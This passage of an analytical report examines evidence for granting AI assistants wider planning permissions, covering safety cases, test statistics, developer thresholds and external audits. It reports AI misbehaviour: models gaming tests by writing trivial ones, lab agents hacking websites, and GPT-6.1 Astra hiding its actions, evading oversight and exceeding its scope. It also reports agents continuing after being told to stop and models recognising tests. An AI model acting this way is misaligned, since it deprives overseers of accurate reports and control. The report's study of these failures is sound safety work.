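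Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by having a language model write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivially easy tests. Its measured score was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, the measured score was lower but the code was better. The approach failed when approval depended on how actions turned out, because the agent again had an incentive to manipulate the results.

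Both of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments with language models had only two steps, and they tested longer sequences only in a simple grid world, so there is little evidence about plans that last for weeks. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from earning reward with a single bad action, such as flattering the user. It also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't understand. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm.

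Bengio and colleagues would rather build an AI that doesn't pursue goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would learn to explain what it observes and to estimate probabilities. If asked about the late project, it might estimate a 30% chance that the supplier will deliver by Friday and explain why, without contacting the supplier. It could also estimate the chance that another agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance exceeded an agreed limit.

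A prediction can change events, for example if a forecast affects an election. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the system predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist or had no influence. This is still a research plan, and no one yet knows whether a system built this way would be accurate enough to supervise a capable agent.

### Four replies

People may choose the more useful agent. Someone with a late project wants the emails sent, and an adviser that only recommends sending them leaves the work to the user. Developers feel this pressure too, because a company that sells advisers could lose its customers to one that sells agents. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This competition is a serious objection to relying on voluntary restraint, but it doesn't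 show that capable agents are safe. Cohen could reply that it is a reason to set limits by law.

Advice also isn't much safer than action if people follow it without thinking. In Yan's experiment, participants who had to judge every action still approved 40% of those that went beyond what they had asked for. If a user sends every email an adviser drafts, the adviser is effectively carrying out the plan, only slightly more slowly. This objection is strongest against an ordinary agent whose developers have taken away its tools, since its training may still reward it for getting people to accept its suggestions. It is weaker against a Scientist AI, which would have no outcome to steer people towards but could still give honest advice that was wrong.

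Ordinary controls may be enough. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that society can manage advanced AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, restricted access and systems that fail safely. It also notes that organisations don't usually let a new system make important decisions until it has worked well on less important ones, so an agent that pursued its goals recklessly would probably fail long before anyone trusted it with much. Banks that let assistants read balances but not move money are following this approach.

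Cohen's argument about testing suggests an answer. An agent might behave well on small jobs because it recognised that it was being tested. The disagreement therefore depends on whether an agent could hide its behaviour for that long, and whether access limits would hold if it did. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-wrote, suggests that policymakers respond to expert disagreement by collecting evidence faster.

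The remaining reply is that today's models aren't the agents Cohen and colleagues describe. In 2024 Cohen himself said that language models were weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. That reply is now weaker, because by July 2026 OpenAI had trained a model specifically for long-running tasks. But the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026 stuck with poor approaches when they had plenty of time and money left. They were nowhere near planning "far more effectively than humans", as the original argument assumes.

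### What developers have promised

Under their own policies, developers set dangerous-capability thresholds and promise stronger safeguards when a model reaches one, rather than banning long-term planners. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, is the company's own policy on severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The harms that second document covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

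*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's summary of the 2025 version published by AI Lab Watch, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to the highest level, Critical. Google DeepMind (2025) has warning levels for signs that a model has started to think deceptively, which it calls instrumental reasoning. Feng and colleagues (2025) note that Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, also have thresholds for long autonomous tasks.

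| Threshold | What it measures | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical cyber ability | Finding unknown weaknesses in secure systems, or attacking well-protected ones, with little or no human guidance | No fixed response in 2025; stricter security and a partial pause in August 2026 |
| OpenAI, High AI self-improvement | Ability to speed up the development of AI | Security controls |
| OpenAI, loss-of-control tiers 1 to 3 | Skill at working alone, deceiving people and evading monitoring | A decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with no release if it isn't |
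| Google DeepMind, instrumental reasoning | Signs of deceptive reasoning | Additional procedures, introduced in September 2025 |
| Anthropic, autonomy (2025) | Ability to do AI research and similar long tasks alone | Stronger safeguards |

None of these thresholds is simply the ability to make a long plan. In its April 2025 update, OpenAI listed "Long-range Autonomy" as a research topic that didn't yet meet its criteria for a full category. The loss-of-control tiers come closest to a threshold for long-range planning. A tier 1 model reliably completes complex, multistep tasks but is less capable than an expert. A tier 2 model matches an expert on long, complex work and can reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. A tier 3 model outperforms the best experts and works alone for long periods, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory,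 except where they concern AI that improves itself.

The tiers combine abilities that customers want, such as doing the long, complex work needed to rescue a late project, with abilities that nobody should want in an assistant, such as hiding things from monitors. A model could therefore meet part of the description of a higher tier by becoming a better planner, without becoming more deceptive.

Staying below every threshold for dangerous abilities doesn't show that a model is fit to plan. Tests for these abilities are meant to find the most a model can do. OpenAI treats a single round of tests as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, and has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. A user, however, needs to know how often the model does ordinary work properly. Losing an important supplier would be a disaster for a small firm, but it is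 far less severe than the harms these thresholds address.

A model that crosses a threshold can still be released. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted Astra's network and tool access, increased monitoring and paused work that didn't meet the new security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model with limits on its cyber abilities.

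The companies can also change these promises. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds.

### Incidents with the laboratories' own agents

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face during a test. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* describes this as an example of how advanced models can break rules while pursuing an assigned goal. OpenAI also apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian government website, according to Eastern Eye. Anthropic found that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. Free Press Journal notes that models are particularly capable of such attacks when developers have lowered their safeguards,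 as they often do to measure a model's capabilities.

A less dramatic case may be more relevant to assistants. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence helped it solve difficult problems but also gave it more chances to do things nobody wanted. Employees saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests.

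Tests can miss such failures because each step may look harmless. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that carries on after being told to stop. If the agent sends another email, a monitor can't identify the problem without the earlier instruction. For customers whose data it doesn't keep, OpenAI's existing safety systems had checked each interaction separately, so the company began testing one that looks for patterns across them.

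In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a security incident, according to ITHome's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On 28 September OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of Astra. Eastern Eye, citing Reuters, reports that in internal tests the model didn't consistently disclose what it had done and could sometimes evade human oversight. Reuters also reported that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model fell short of what the company requires.

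These cases resemble the failures users have reported with their own agents, which used methods nobody had approved. They don't show an agent planning to protect its reward from human interference, so they support only part of Cohen and colleagues' argument. Testing missed the long-horizon model's failures but caught some of GPT-6.1 Astra's, which suggests that models can't yet reliably hide such behaviour. But nobody can tell from the failures the tests caught how many others they missed.

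OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI admits that these requirements slow its releases, which makes them stronger evidence of caution than a promise with no such drawback.

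### What this means for assistants on sale

OpenAI launched dots the day after it postponed GPT-6.1 Astra, but dots ran on a different model, so the postponement is not evidence that they were unsafe. The break-ins are not evidence of that either, since agents under test may work with fewer safeguards than a dot does.

The July report is harder to dismiss because dots also work on long tasks, and long use revealed failures that OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. A dot that passes short tests could still behave badly in the third week of a project.

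A developer can also replace the model behind an assistant without changing the product's name or the user's settings. If a user has allowed a dot to reply to suppliers because it did this well for two months, that record is evidence only about the old model. The new model may plan better but be less careful to stay within its permissions, as GPT-6.1 Astra appears to have been.

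## What evidence would justify letting an assistant do more of the planning?

A developer should justify each new planning permission separately, with evidence from the kind of work it covers. To let an assistant rearrange a user's week without asking, the developer would need roughly 900 to 1,000 realistic tests without a serious mistake, plus evidence that the assistant stays in scope, resists attacks and recovers when something goes wrong. No developer appears to have published a numerical threshold like this. The developer would need far fewer tests if the user could undo the assistant's changes, so making mistakes less harmful may be the easiest way to justify a wider permission.

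### A safety case for one permission

Safety cases have a long history in safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Feng and colleagues list four parts of a safety case: the objectives a system must meet, the argument that it meets them, the evidence, and the scope within which the case holds.

For the week of meetings, the claim could be that the assistant carries out a seriously bad plan less than once in 300 weeks. That rate comes from the earlier example, in which a bad plan wasted 300 times as much time as asking the user. A plan might count as seriously bad if it breaks a limit the user set or causes a loss as large as driving away an important supplier. The developer has to set this definition before testing, or it could later dismiss unfavorable results as matters of taste.

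The case for letting an assistant do more of the planning depends partly on the conditions of use. Suppose the assistant may move up to ten meetings within the coming week, during the working hours of everyone involved. It can read the user's mail and calendar, but it can't delete a meeting or write new text in an invitation. The user gets a list of the changes immediately. The permission covers one version of the model with one set of tools.

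The developer also has to state in the case what would end the permission. It should lapse if the developer changes the model or the tools, and the developer should suspend it if the assistant breaks a user's limit or somebody finds an attack that works. For ordinary bad plans, the developer should set a number that would end the permission. At the permitted rate, there would be an average of three bad plans in 900 weeks, and the chance of eight or more would be only about 1%, so eight would be strong evidence that the claim was false. A sensible developer would pause sooner, because going back to asking takes each user only about ten minutes a week.

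OpenAI similarly paused access to the long-task model described in the previous section. It restored limited access after adding monitoring of the model's whole course of work and giving users more control.

### How many tests are enough?

If an assistant fails at a rate f, its chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives

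n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

If an assistant has no failures in n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. An assistant with a true failure rate of one in 300 weeks would have about a 5% chance of completing 900 weeks without a failure. If the developer rounds the required success rate to 0.997, the number of failure-free weeks needed rises from 900 to 1,000.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure | Example |
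|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 47 | A plan for the week that the user has a day to undo |
| 1 in 300 | 900 | 1,400 | The same plan with no easy way to undo it |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | Sending a confidential file to a stranger |

The first two rows describe the same assistant doing the same job. In the earlier example, having a day to undo any change lowered the required success rate to 90%. It also reduces the number of tests the assistant must pass without a failure from 900 to about 30.

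The developer has to choose the number of tests in advance. If it keeps adding tests until the result looks good enough, it will pass unreliable assistants more than 5% of the time.

Requiring a flawless run would also reject many good assistants. An assistant that succeeds in 99.9% of weeks, well above the required rate, has only a 41% chance of completing 900 weeks without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need to fail only about once in 8,500 weeks. Allowing one failure in a longer test would be fairer, but someone has to judge every plan. At ten minutes each, 900 plans take 150 hours to judge and 300,000 take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. For rare and severe harms, removing the assistant's ability to cause them is more practical than testing.

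The same arithmetic limits tests of self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study, used the American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its baseline. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were at least as safe, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't show this before the cars went on sale.

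A calendar assistant is easier to test than a self-driving car in one way, because thousands of copies can work through simulated weeks at once. But everyone agrees on what counts as a road death, and there are good figures for human drivers. There seems to be no agreed definition of a badly planned week, or any measurement of how often human assistants produce one.

### Six kinds of evidence

The most important measure is the share of weeks the assistant rearranges without a serious mistake, and the pass mark is 900 weeks without one. The weeks should come from real calendars, with their owners' permission, and include awkward ones, such as a week with a public holiday in only one of the team's countries. The owners and the people whose meetings moved should judge the plans, because an answer key can't record how much each meeting matters.

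The nearest existing tests are NATURAL PLAN's scheduling task and TREK, which tests unstated needs but only for trips. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93% on the scheduling task, but on only 50 problems, so even a perfect score would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. GPT-5.6 produced workable plans for fewer than half of TREK's solvable requests.

An assistant can also avoid harm by stopping to ask when it is unsure. If it drafts a bad plan in 2% of weeks, it must hold back at least five-sixths of those plans to bring the rate down to 1 in 300. Testers should include weeks when the calendar lacks information the assistant needs. They should count needless questions as well as missed mistakes, because an assistant could avoid carrying out any unapproved bad plan by always asking. A reasonable pass mark would be to hold back five-sixths of the bad plans while asking about no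 more than a tenth of the good ones.

The experiment by Kaddour and colleagues comes closest to the evidence needed, but its reviewing agents were barely better than chance at telling successful work from failed work. TREK is more encouraging, because GPT-5.6 refused nearly all the impossible requests. But noticing that no suitable flight exists is easier than noticing that two colleagues each think their own meeting matters most.

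Testers should separately measure the share of weeks in which the assistant does anything the user hasn't authorised, because a user might be delighted with a plan that depended on reading a colleague's private mail. They should block the ordinary solution, since agents often look for unacceptable methods when the acceptable one fails. They should also state a limit early and check that the assistant still follows it after the software has compressed the conversation. To pass, the assistant would need to have no violations in 900 weeks tested this way.

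OpenAI's test of dots whose authorisation changed partway through their work is the closest match. OpenAI found some moderate violations, so dots wouldn't have met this standard, though it may have made the tasks harder than everyday work.

A success rate is less informative for prompt injection, because the attacker chooses the text and can keep changing it. Testers should know how the defences work, have a fixed period, such as two weeks, to attack the assistant, and revise their attacks after each failure. The assistant passes if none of their messages makes it break the conditions of use. OpenAI's test of Operator comes closest to this, but it used 31 scenarios fixed in advance.

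The safety case should also assume that an attack will eventually succeed. Under the conditions above, an attacker who took control of the assistant could scatter ten meetings across the week, but couldn't use an invitation to send out the user's private mail. That limit holds only if the software around the model enforces it.

To measure recovery from errors, testers can interrupt the assistant halfway through a plan, have a colleague decline the new time, or cut the connection to the calendar. They then count how often the assistant finishes correctly or puts everything back as it was. If it recovers 59 times out of 59, testers can be 95% confident that it recovers at least 95% of the time. At a 95% recovery rate, if something goes wrong partway through one week in 20, one week in 400 would end badly, which is most of the allowance.

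OSWorld 2.0 measures recovery only indirectly. Its long tasks give agents many chances to make and repair mistakes, but its score depends on the finished work. Restoring a calendar also doesn't undo everything that followed from the change, since a colleague may already have bought a train ticket for the new date.

Finally, the developer needs a record from real users who must still approve each plan. An obvious measure is how often they reject a plan as seriously bad or undo it later, but this can miss bad plans because users may approve them without reading them. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article about Anthropic's research on Claude Code, reports that users approved 93% of permission requests, but that rate doesn't distinguish good actions from careless approvals.

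If users catch only a fraction d of bad plans, a clean record has to be 1/d times as long. The catch rate in Yan's experiment was 60% when participants judged every action. At that rate, the developer would need 1,500 approved plans with no serious complaint instead of 900. If users caught only a third of bad plans, it would need 2,700. The developer could estimate d by occasionally showing volunteers a plan it knows is bad and cancelling the plan if they approve it. Anthropic's study of Claude Code is the closest existing record, but most of it covers software work.

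### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent, resemble real use and apply to the assistant now on sale.

A model update can suddenly make the last assumption false. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at both honesty and asking permission. GPT-6 Astra's track record would therefore have made the newer model look safer than it was. OpenAI noticed because it tested the new model before releasing it.

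Large companies can rebuild an assistant's track record quickly. If a thousand users each let the assistant rearrange one week, the developer gets 1,000 results in a week. A small firm with 50 users would need 18 weeks to collect 900, and its supplier might replace the model before then.

Those thousand results may not be independent either. Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data that agents tend to succeed every time or fail every time when they repeat a task. If testers run 100 different weeks nine times each, and the assistant always does the same thing with the same week, they have only 100 independent results. A flawless score would then be consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%.

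Failures can also be correlated across users, because they all rely on copies of the same model. With a million users each getting one plan a week, a failure rate of 1 in 300 could mean about 3,300 bad plans every week. It could also mean no bad plans for nearly six years and then a million in one week, perhaps because of an unusual holiday or a faulty update. Support staff might cope with the first pattern but would be very unlikely to manage the second. Tests on ordinary weeks wouldn't reveal the difference.

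The results of an attack test become less useful as attackers change their methods. A developer could repeat the test every few months, but each result would still reflect only the attacks the testers thought of.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI has recommended that developers track whether models recognise tests and set specific thresholds for blocking progress. Supervised use partly addresses this problem because the meetings are real, but an assistant may still be able to tell that a person will check its plan.

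The developer can reduce this problem by continuing to check plans after it grants the permission. If the assistant couldn't tell which plans people would review, it couldn't behave well only on those. If a million users each requested one plan a week, a random 1% sample would contain 10,000 plans. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, so a small firm would have to use a much smaller sample.

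### Proposals for widening permission

Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to extend an assistant's permissions in stages. One way to compare them is to ask what would happen under each if a developer replaced the assistant's model.

Feng and colleagues suggest autonomy certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may work, given its model, tools and setting. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent acts at that level and no higher. A third party, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. The new model would invalidate the certificate, so on Tuesday night the assistant would have to go back to asking. The third party could review a small change faster.

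A certificate would show how independently an agent acts, but not how well. An assistant could always ask before consequential actions, as its certificate required, and still make bad plans. Feng and colleagues therefore suggest that an autonomy case could form part of a safety case.

Another approach is to give an assistant permission for one type of action at a time, with an expiry date on each permission. It might read calendars freely, move internal meetings for the next three months, and still need approval to move a call with a supplier. When a permission expires, the assistant goes back to asking unless somebody renews it. A small firm could do this without waiting for an outside certifier. But the model could change before a permission expires, so the firm would also need a rule about updates.

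GitLab, which sells tools to software developers, recommends expanding an agent's autonomy in stages. The agent first makes suggestions, then acts with approval, and eventually works alone within set limits. Before each step, the agent should meet a numerical standard over enough cases, but GitLab leaves the number to each firm. Once an agent has met the standard, GitLab says reviewers should ask why its autonomy hasn't grown further. This shifts the burden of proof onto the people who want to be careful. That makes sense when the agent would be doing more of the same work, but a good record of rescheduling internal meetings is weak evidence about how well it would reschedule calls with suppliers.

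*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* proposes software that would respond to an update automatically. The software records which evidence supports each permission and what that evidence assumes. On Tuesday night, it would detect that the test results depended on the old model, and might restrict the assistant to making suggestions until it passed new tests. The assistant could also lose permission without a model change. For example, results from ordinary weeks might not apply during a merger, when half the staff have new managers.

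The software also numbers each version of an agent's authority. Suppose the assistant gets permission to move a meeting under version 41, but its authority is reduced in version 42 before the change reaches the calendar. The software rejects the change as out of date, even if the permission's expiry date hasn't passed. This check relies on somebody having correctly listed what each piece of evidence assumes. The only tests so far used simulated trading, and they don't show that the design prevents harm elsewhere.

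On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write a structured safety argument before the reinforcement-learning stage of training an advanced model. According to The Indian Express, the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review the argument, and each could veto the training run. The safety argument and any incidents would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the affected run would pause automatically.

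Some of these rules would also suit an assistant. For instance, a developer could suspend its permission to rearrange calendars if nobody looked at a serious complaint within an hour. But OpenAI's proposal covers training and excludes deployment, so it wouldn't determine what a customer's assistant may do after its model changes. thezvi welcomes the list of measures but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

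### Who checks the evidence?

OpenAI now requires a safety review before releasing a model, and says it considers whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These people know the systems well, but the company makes money when a product passes review.

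An outsider checking the calendar permission would need test weeks that the developer hadn't seen, the freedom to publish a failing result, and the results of every run, including those the developer abandoned. So far, developers have given outsiders only some of these.

In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found weaknesses in the monitoring and a possible way for coding agents to exceed their permissions. A safety case that relied on that monitoring would have been weaker than it looked, so outside checks can be worthwhile.

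The public learned less than OpenAI, which received a 61-page report. METR and Redwood agreed to publish a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently reveal what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for longer assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

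Apollo will be able to disclose more than the evaluators in the summer pilot could. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that a team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

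Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

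Access to staff matters because employees may know about failures that don't appear in the test results. The developer of a calendar assistant might have discarded a hundred weeks from its tests because the calendars were "unrealistic", and an outsider who saw only the final figures wouldn't know to ask about them.

The four assessments also focus on models during training and internal use. They could support part of a safety case for the calendar, such as the claim that monitoring would catch an assistant that hid its actions. They aren't designed to test whether customers' assistants make good plans.

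ITPro reports that OpenAI also linked the assessments to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September to accept independent assessments of its safety controls. Common standards would make such assessments easier to compare. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Because its members would be developers, someone independent would still need to apply its standards.

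### What developers have done so far

OpenAI has already widened one permission based on its own tests. In April 2026 it gave Codex, its coding agent, a mode called Auto-review, in which a second agent decides many of the approval requests that would otherwise go to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that good results on tests of dangerous actions gave OpenAI enough confidence to use the mode internally, and that Codex in this mode stops for a person roughly 200 times less often than with manual approval.

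In an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted part of the computer and needed no review. A second agent reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and refusing seven. After the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and asked the user in three.

These figures measure how many interruptions Auto-review prevents, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. Even if people had checked every approval and found no mistakes, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.42%, slightly too high to show that the rate is below 1 in 300. That bound may be acceptable for code that programmers can test and reverse, but the calendar permission would need more evidence.

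Auto-review also treats some types of action differently. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Auto-review*, when Codex needs approval to control an app on the user's computer, the request still goes to the user. In this respect, promotion by action type is already in use, though autonomy certificates and permissions that change automatically with the evidence remain proposals.

OpenAI's leaders have recently proposed a different kind of numerical limit. They want companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes set levels of capability, the Greek technology site InfoCom reported on 1 December. Those levels would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. Developers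 could use such a limit to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, but a model below it could still make mistakes such as moving the wrong meeting.
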